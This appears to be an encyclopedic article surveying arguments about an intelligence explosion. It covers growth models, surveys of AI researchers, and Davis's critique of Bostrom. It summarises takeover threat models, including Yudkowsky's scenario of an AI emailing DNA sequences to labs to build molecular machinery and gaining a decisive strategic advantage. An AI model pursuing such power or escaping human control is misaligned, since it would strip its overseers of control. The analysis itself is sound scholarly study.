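# AI researchers' published arguments against an intelligence explosion

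## What an intelligence explosion is, and the arguments made for it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. For decades people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums, until philosophers and writers on AI safety formulated it more carefully. Several AI researchers, including Toby Walsh, François Chollet, Tim Dettmers and Nathan Lambert, have argued in print that an intelligence explosion cannot happen or is unlikely. The dispute now has practical importance because leading AI companies talk of giving their own systems more and more of the work of building the next ones.

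Many writers use "technological singularity" for the same event, but the term has other meanings. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers noted that some people use it for any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable, and a few use it for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took Good's explosion as the core sense. Walsh uses the term for exponential growth in machine intelligence far past the human level.

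Recursive self-improvement is the loop that drives an intelligence explosion. An AI system improves its own code or a successor, and the improved system does the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, extends the term to cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

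### Good's argument

Good needed only a paragraph. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Its successor would be a better designer again, and could do the same in turn.

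Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He hoped this would happen. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he expected one by 2000.

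Good only implies step 4, and nearly all the later argument is about it. Even if a machine could design a better one, the improvement might be small or take a long time. If the gains shrink from one machine to the next, the sequence can continue forever without reaching a remarkable level of intelligence.

### How large each gain has to be

Chalmers restated the argument as a set of premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. He argued that there will be human-level AI, probably within centuries. Within decades of that there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and within further decades superintelligence. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

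He gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to as well. His argument that AI would then surpass the human level relies on what he called extendible methods. Programmers can nearly always improve a working program, and the same is true of a learning algorithm. He noted that brain emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

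The last step, from somewhat better than human to vastly better, extends Good's reasoning by induction. If a machine exceeds its maker's intelligence by some amount δ, and every such machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The repetition relies on an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

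Machines could keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion if the gains shrank fast enough. If every generation improves on its maker by 10 per cent, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

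Chalmers's argument requires proportionality to hold only for one class of systems and for a hundred or so steps. It also works without a single thing called intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. A narrower ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, is enough, as long as abilities that people care about rise along with it.

Chalmers also listed three kinds of obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The first are structural: humans may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or may fall just short of the level needed to build something smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish. The second are correlation obstacles, where programming ability rises sharply but the ability to do science or make peace does not. The third are obstacles of manifestation, where the capacity exists but resources run out, disaster strikes, or people or machines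 choose not to proceed. Chalmers thought this last group was the most serious, and that lack of will was the most likely obstacle within it.

Of the structural obstacles, he worried most about diminishing returns. He answered this worry with an example. The gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, he argued, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because it credits one person with a result that also drew on generations of other people's mathematics, and because we can learn little from comparing two people about how much the tenth machine in a series could improve on the ninth.

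The point came up again when a journal published 26 commentaries on the paper. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that ever-smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that his definitions rule out such a series because they require every increase to be at least δ. His logic was right, but it leaves open whether real machines will satisfy the definition. By his count, seven of the commentators were wholehearted sceptics, and three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on proportionality.

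Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment." Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a system's intelligence can produce after the system has used it to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of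 a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example does show how much a small difference in returns, or a delay in the feedback loop, can change the outcome.

He then sketched three futures. If k is below 1, the result is a fizzle. Most search problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an effort w spent on self-improvement returns only about log(w), and reinvesting that adds very little. Engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find it not worth the money. If k is slightly above 1, the result is what he called combustion. AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, no single system matters much compared with billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. If k is well above 1, a system rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and each gain leads to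 further gains before anyone has to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. He argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in cognition, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He also argued that an AI could use its discoveries to give itself a bigger or faster brain, which humans never could. He called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it leaves open whether an engineer faces the same difficulties as natural selection. Other evidence he mentioned is mixed. Exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in rating, but chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. He wanted every party to write down its curve of returns and say which historical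 observations would refute it.

### The growth equation and its four cases

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the formula that most later writers use. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky uses "optimization power" differently, to mean the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes.

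*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains why Bostrom, a philosopher, expected the ratio to be large. Once machines reached the human level, the field would attract much more money and talent. Later, at the "crossover", the system itself would start to do most of the work of improving itself, so O would rise with I. Recalcitrance might also be low, because one missing insight could unlock further progress, a project could buy far more hardware, and a machine could read the whole internet. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he could not rule out decades.

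Part of this looks weak. A comment under the guide pointed out that developers were unlikely to leave cheap hardware and a readable internet unused until their system reached the human level. Large language models have since confirmed this, because developers build them by training on a large share of the public web. The guide also breaks the chapter's reasoning into ten steps, and it cites no page of the book for the step that says recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

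That step decides the outcome. The table shows this by working through the ratio under four assumptions about R, with the system doing all of its own improving, so that O = aI for some constant a. Here k is a constant, c is a/k, and I₀ is the starting intelligence. The last column sets c and I₀ to 1 and measures time in years.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Solution | Years to reach 2, 4 and 8 times the start |
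|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: R = k | dI/dt = cI | Exponential: I = I₀e^(ct) | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 |
| Proportional to I: R = kI | dI/dt = c | Linear: I = I₀ + ct | 1, 3, 7 |
| Proportional to I²: R = kI² | dI/dt = c/I | Square root: I = √(I₀² + 2ct) | 1.5, 7.5, 31.5 |
| Inversely proportional to I: R = k/I | dI/dt = cI² | Without bound: I = I₀/(1 − cI₀t) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 (no limit at 1) |

All four rows describe a machine that improves itself indefinitely and applies all its intelligence to the task. In the linear row, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before, and in the square-root row, four times as long. Someone who expects steady, undramatic progress can therefore accept Bostrom's equation and disagree with him only about R. If R rises with I but less than proportionally, growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential.

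Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the linear case as a criticism. He let both O and R rise linearly with I, added a constant contribution from human researchers, and found that the rate of growth settles at a fixed value. He expected R to rise because a system makes the easy discoveries first, which leaves the ones that are harder to find. His claim that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance is too strong, because the reading guide lists several paths on which Bostrom did expect it, including better diet, more efficient organisations and, eventually, brain emulation. The criticism is stronger against Bostrom's assumptions about AI itself after crossover.

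Sebastian Benthall then asked which parts of a predicting machine could improve through self-modification alone. The machine can compute its inferences more accurately until they are perfect, and it can run faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better prior beliefs without evidence, and new evidence has to come from outside. This argument works against an intelligence explosion in a sealed system that edits its own code, but Yudkowsky had already defined self-improvement more broadly, to include a system that earns money for more server time or builds a better chip factory. Benthall conceded that his argument is not decisive, because how hard it is to get data and hardware depends on the environment.

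Bostrom used the case in the bottom row of the table. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, Bostrom took machine capability to double about every 18 months and inferred that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. If constant outside effort (O) produces exponential growth in intelligence (I), then dI/dt is proportional to I while O stays fixed, so recalcitrance (R) must be falling as 1/I. If the machine then takes over the effort, O becomes proportional to I, and dI/dt becomes proportional to I². On these assumptions, Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. But the inference holds only if the outside effort was constant, and Thorstad objects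 that chip makers kept up their pace by putting ever more labour and capital into research.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before that date, and accounts for the time each round of improvement takes, which earlier models left out. If this generation time stays fixed, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain on each round.

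### Five claims that often travel together

Talk of "the" intelligence explosion usually bundles at least five claims:

1. The loop exists: AI systems contribute to building better AI systems.
2. Its returns are high enough for progress to accelerate.
3. The ceiling on machine intelligence lies far above the human level.
4. The change is fast in calendar time.
5. Superior intelligence brings superior power.

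Evidence that AI helps with AI research means little until someone measures the size of the effect, because a feedback loop can be real but too small to notice. The reading guide on Bostrom gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

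"Accelerate" is also ambiguous, because under exponential growth the yearly increase gets larger while the percentage rate stays the same, and that rate may be small. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. He and others therefore associate the dramatic conclusions only with very fast exponential growth or with growth like that in the table's bottom row.

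Returns can be high now even if growth later stops at a low ceiling. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. The growth was so steep that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Chalmers argues that, for intelligence, it would be an unlikely coincidence if evolution had stopped close to the maximum that physics allows. That is a fair reason to doubt that humans mark the limit, but much less can be inferred from it about how far above them the limit lies or how hard it would be to approach.

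Bostrom's equation doesn't specify whether one unit of time is a day or a decade, so how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen needs a separate argument. Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to 1985 work by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If human-level machines design processors and double their own speed after two years, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Machines could become faster in this way without becoming more intelligent, or vice versa.

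The claim that such an AI would gain power depends least on the mathematics. Bostrom held that a system which undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a technological lead to dominate the world. In Yudkowsky's scenario for how this could happen, the AI works out protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses what they send back to build molecular machinery. Each step rests on claims about laboratories, materials and human institutions, which someone could reject while accepting every curve in the table. Chalmers's correlation obstacles also apply here, since an ability to write better AI software may not carry over to winning a war.

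Someone can believe that human-level AI will arrive without accepting any of the five. If a machine matches a good researcher but costs more to run, people may never use it to develop its successor, which is close to what happens in Yudkowsky's fizzle. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but still rejects the explosion based solely on his arguments about growth. Chalmers also pointed out that the loop could in principle start below the human level, with any system that can improve itself or design a better one. An argument that today's machines fall short of human intelligence therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion.

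## How AI researchers as a group have judged the idea, from the 2009 AAAI panel to 2026

Doubt about an intelligence explosion was common among AI researchers before most of the published critiques appeared. In 2009 a panel of senior researchers said they were sceptical, and in three surveys between 2016 and 2023 about half of the respondents thought the argument for an explosion was unlikely to be right. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents gave the argument the lowest available rating, while about three in ten thought it was probably correct.

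### The AAAI panel

The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened the panel in 2008 to consider where AI research might lead in the long term. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

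The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but they thought the two situations were very different. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, while AI scientists openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

The panel's brief pointed members to the idea's sources by mentioning Good's paper and the writer Vernor Vinge's work on the singularity. Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as a point "where computers one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". This description includes the loop in Good's argument but not how much each computer improves on the last.

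The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They gave no vote count and no reasons, although one group of panellists proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different versions of it, which is odd given the panel's confidence that one was unlikely.

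The chairs called their report interim and said the final report had not yet come out. It was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a 2012 book reprinted it. AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 conference briefing and a newspaper article, but no final report. The interim report is good evidence of what prominent researchers believed in 2009, but it doesn't give reasons for those beliefs, so Thorstad, who quotes the panel at the start of his critique, had to supply the arguments himself.

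### The survey question

A series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, provides better evidence of how common the doubts were. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Each person received a random subset of the questions, and 232 answered the question about the explosion argument.

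AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) presented an argument that some people had made and asked respondents, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, "improvements in AI will accelerate the ..." Within "a short period (less than 5 years)", this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster."

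AI Impacts put the same question to new samples in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey again drew on authors from the two conferences and received 738 responses (a 17 per cent response rate). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses (15 per cent). The table combines the 2016 and 2022 figures with those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

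| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Number who answered | 232 | 386 | 299 |

François Chollet's 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion cited the 2016 survey, saying that 29 per cent of researchers thought one likely or very likely and a further 21 per cent thought it a serious possibility. Both figures match the paper, but the 21 per cent had chosen the answer "about even chance", which Chollet reworded as "serious possibility". The other 50 per cent called the argument unlikely or quite unlikely.

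That share was 46 per cent in 2022 and 47 per cent in 2023. A random sample of 300 people has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so these small changes may be noise. In all three years the median respondent chose "about even chance".

The critics therefore belonged to the largest group of respondents, but their view was not a consensus. The lowest band presumably includes both researchers who think an intelligence explosion is impossible and those who give it, say, a 15 per cent chance, so the share who rule it out altogether must be smaller than the 20 to 26 per cent in that row.

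### What respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with

The question is about technological progress as a whole, while Good's argument is about machine intelligence, so a respondent's answer may not reflect their view of his argument. Someone who expects machine intelligence to rise very fast might still answer "unlikely" because they think laboratory experiments and factories would hold back everything else. Another respondent might answer "likely" without believing in superintelligence at all, if they expect a tenfold speed-up from machines that are no cleverer than good human scientists but far more numerous.

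It is also conditional, because respondents had to imagine AI systems already did nearly all research and development, and in 2016 many of them thought that was very far off. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do the job of an AI researcher. The median estimate was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. By 2023 the forecasts for some parts of the job were much closer. Respondents as a group put AI's ability to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper 19 years away.

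Respondents also answered two more direct questions about the speed of change, both of which assumed "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first was how likely global technological improvement would then be to increase dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer in all three surveys was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The second was how likely there would then be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer within two years was 10 per cent in all three surveys. Within thirty years, it was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in both later surveys.

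These answers suggest that many researchers doubted the speed of an explosion more than its eventual result. This is also why people can cite the same survey on both sides. In 2017 Grace and colleagues used the two-year answers to summarise explosive progress after high-level machine intelligence as "possible but improbable". A reader who looked only at the thirty-year answers would conclude that most researchers expected a dramatic acceleration.

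The 2022 survey also touches on the returns that Yudkowsky and Chalmers argued about. AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the researcher effort. The median answer was 25 per cent less. Respondents thought hardware mattered more. Their median estimate was that AI would have made 60 per cent less progress if computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold.

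Suppose the same relation held when effort increased, so that each doubling of researcher effort multiplied progress by four thirds. Ten times the effort would then produce about 2.6 times the progress, and a tenfold speed-up would need roughly 250 times the effort. This extrapolates a guess about the past well beyond the question respondents answered, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues suspected that some people had misunderstood that question, because so many answered 0 or 100 per cent. But the calculation shows why a researcher might accept that AI will automate research and still doubt the explosion. Someone who expects an explosion could reply that 250 times the effort is achievable once researchers are programs that can be copied, provided there is enough hardware to run them.

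### How far to trust the answers

The surveys are fairly good evidence of how common each opinion was among people who publish at these conferences. In 2016, Grace and colleagues left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. They also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied and judged the differences small, although respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1.

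The surveys are weaker evidence about what will happen than about what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues warned in 2024 that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting, and their results show how much the phrasing of a question matters. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Answers about the explosion argument may be just as sensitive to wording.

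The answers also do not show whether respondents had encountered safety writers' own arguments. The summary they read was a few lines long and did not mention recalcitrance, proportionality or returns on cognitive reinvestment. In 2016, 39 per cent said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 33 per cent said little or very little. But a person can think hard about dates without considering whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

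*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Both could be true, but neither shows how many of the sceptics had a good objection, because multiple-choice answers don't record people's reasons.

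For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to anyone who didn't know it. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which does the same "even faster and better", until capabilities grow beyond human comprehension. This definition is closer to Good's idea than a tenfold speed-up in technology is, and a researcher could consistently accept one and reject the other.

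### Since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. This does not by itself show that belief in an intelligence explosion rose, because the same date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 while the median answers to all the questions about an explosion stayed the same.

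According to the survey team, the new survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample comes. This gap matters more each year, since those researchers have the closest view of automated AI research.

Other recent forecasting questions cover milder outcomes, or only the first step. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites forecasts from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. That would be a much smaller change than the tenfold speed-up in Grace's question, but these forecasters had to estimate its probability by a fixed date, without assuming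 that AI already did nearly all the research.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said that AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21 per cent expected this within two years. Only 3 per cent said it would never happen. The sample is small, and the question was whether recursive self-improvement exists, so someone who answered "already" might still expect each round to produce smaller gains than the last.

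In September 2026 more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Some press accounts emphasised that no intelligence explosion has happened yet, while others emphasised that a turning point may be near, with the outcome far from certain. These statements are compatible, and a survey respondent who had ticked "about even chance" could agree with all of them.

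People choose whether to put their names to a paper, so the list of authors can't show how many researchers share their view. It does include people from the companies that the surveys tend to miss. Clark had already gone further in a forecast of his own in May 2026, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. He did not specify in that forecast how much better the successor would be.

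## Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2015

The AAAI panel and the survey respondents left no record of why they doubted an intelligence explosion, but Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published his reasons. He works on commonsense reasoning, which aims to give programs everyday knowledge. A person uses such knowledge to infer, for example, that an overflowing pitcher holds less than the bottle used to fill it. Davis reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed in 2015.

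In February 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a reply by Rob Bensinger, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Bensinger thought the review was one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions he had seen, but said Davis had overstated several of Bostrom's claims.

Davis called the book's first three chapters the best survey he had read of the possible routes to superintelligence. Most of his objections concern the later chapters, where Bostrom argues that a machine would rise quickly past human level and become enormously powerful as a result.

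### Intelligence as a single number

Davis first objected to Bostrom's treatment of intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". He was criticizing Bostrom's fourth chapter, which gives the rate at which intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Davis expected Bostrom to reply that the single number is a simplification, but argued that without it Bostrom has much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

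Bensinger pointed out that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite, describes his equations as illustrations, and mentions in a note that ability could be represented as a surface in many dimensions. Bostrom also imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would still have no idea what it could do. These passages show that Bostrom didn't believe in a single scale, but they don't answer Davis, who had already allowed for that and was asking what happens to Bostrom's conclusion without one.

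Bensinger's better answer was to restate the argument without the scale. He borrowed Chalmers's version, which needs only a self-improving ability such as programming. He then listed the questions that he thought decide the matter:

1. Will the first superintelligence come from AI that improves itself?
2. How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
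3. Will those gains speed up, or repeatedly stall?
4. Will other important abilities rise too, or lag far behind?
5. How fast will all this happen?

This is clearer than the equation, and it amounts to conceding much of Davis's point. Using an equation with one variable assumes an answer to the fourth question, because a single number can't rise in one respect and lag in another. Without that assumption, someone has to answer the question with evidence. Bensinger answered that a self-improving AI would choose to learn the useful skills first, such as electrical engineering before impressionist painting. That gives the AI a motive to learn engineering, but it doesn't show that it would learn quickly.

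A second reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, agrees that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger with models with more than one dimension. It sketches one that treats intelligence as a list of abilities, each with its own recalcitrance. The post concludes that a fast takeoff is still likely unless every ability that matters for self-improvement hits an obstacle.

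That conclusion assumes the abilities can substitute for each other. If AI research needs all of them, an obstacle in one is enough to limit overall progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding which experiments are worth running. A machine that writes code a thousand times faster but is no better at choosing experiments would not quite double the speed of their work. Whether the abilities can substitute for each other is a factual question about research, which is easy to miss when looking only at the equation.

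The economist Robin Hanson drew a stronger conclusion from the same starting point. In another review of Bostrom's book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) quotes him as saying that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson therefore couldn't see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. Large language models are evidence against his view, since a single training run makes the same model better at translation, arithmetic and programming. But they still improve more at some tasks than others, and Davis's objection depends only on that unevenness.

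The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that nobody can turn this into one number without arbitrary choices. One weighting of the tasks might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible weighting gives something very different. Without an ordering, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". Bostrom uses a single scale in his prose as well as in his equations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which he describes a machine rising from below the human baseline to parity with one person, then with all of humanity, and then beyond.

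A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, so it ranks above them under almost any weighting of abilities. But "human level" has no definite location for a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and Bostrom measures the length of a takeoff from that point. If "human level" means matching people at every task, the machine will already be far ahead at most tasks by then, and the remaining step to superintelligence may be short. If it means matching them on average, the takeoff starts earlier and lasts longer, even though the machine develops in the same way in both cases.

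Davis was therefore right that the speed of the rise depends on the idealization. He neither showed nor claimed that an explosion is impossible without it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument offers little reassurance either, because they expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors, and they warn that a system that makes such errors may still have outstanding general intelligence.

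### From the village idiot to Einstein

Bostrom's first chapter compares AI progress to a train that may go through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. Later he borrows Yudkowsky's argument that the gap in intelligence between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. If so, a machine that took decades to get from the level of a mouse to that of an ordinary person might reach Einstein's level very quickly after that.

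Davis called the comparison "true and important" but rejected the inference. He argued that people know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that everyone does, because minds like Einstein's are much rarer. A small difference between two brains can still be very hard to find and reproduce.

Bensinger replied that if one generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, engineers using deliberate design should be able to do much more. Einstein's example is good evidence that the physical difference between him and other people is small. But Davis's argument was about how much people know, and random recombination produced Einstein without any understanding, over millions of births. Bostrom's argument requires recalcitrance to be low just above the human level, and neither the size of that difference nor Einstein's existence establishes this.

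Davis also read Bostrom as saying that anyone with a human-level machine could make it superintelligent by making it faster and bigger. He answered that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can, but it takes ten times as long.

This is correct about what the two machines can eventually do, and Bostrom had allowed for it. *Superintelligence 5*, the online reading group's guide to his third chapter, says that he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective one combines many smaller minds, and a quality one can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast machine could use its extra time to design a cleverer one. This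 step repeats Good's argument, so it needs its own evidence about returns.

Davis's example is much weaker as an argument that speed doesn't matter. Bensinger took up Bostrom's claim that a speed-up of at least a million times is physically possible, which rests on comparisons such as transistor switching rates with neuron firing rates. At that speed, a group of AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. A rival working at human speed would need a million years to match one year of their work, so it would in effect lose any competition with them.

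But the figure is for components, and a transistor's speed advantage disappears if the program needs a million steps for something a brain does in one. Bensinger acknowledged that an AI that doesn't resemble a human might be slower than people at some tasks. He also conceded that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thought does. So the reply refutes Davis's point about speed for work that consists of thinking, but the point still partly holds for work that depends on physical processes.

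Davis argued that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across species, because nobody has a useful way to measure intelligence across them. Brundage quotes a similar point that Yoshua Bengio made in 2015. Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. He said this was only an informed guess.

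### Elephants, mice and power

Bostrom's book opens with the claim that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in human cognitive ability, which brought agriculture, industry and control of the planet. Davis replied that brains had grown much more before humans evolved, without bringing comparable power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of people to mice, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

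Davis's elephant example better supports a different objection, that more hardware doesn't guarantee more intelligence, which is how Bengio used elephants. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice, but few people would say they are more intelligent by anything like the same factor. To separate intelligence from power, Davis needed a creature that was far more intelligent than its neighbours but no more powerful.

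Davis offered something closer to that in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. He said that if someone put a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however intelligent he was. Bensinger had also used a time traveller in his reply, but that traveller went back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology he wanted, and could plausibly become rich and dominant.

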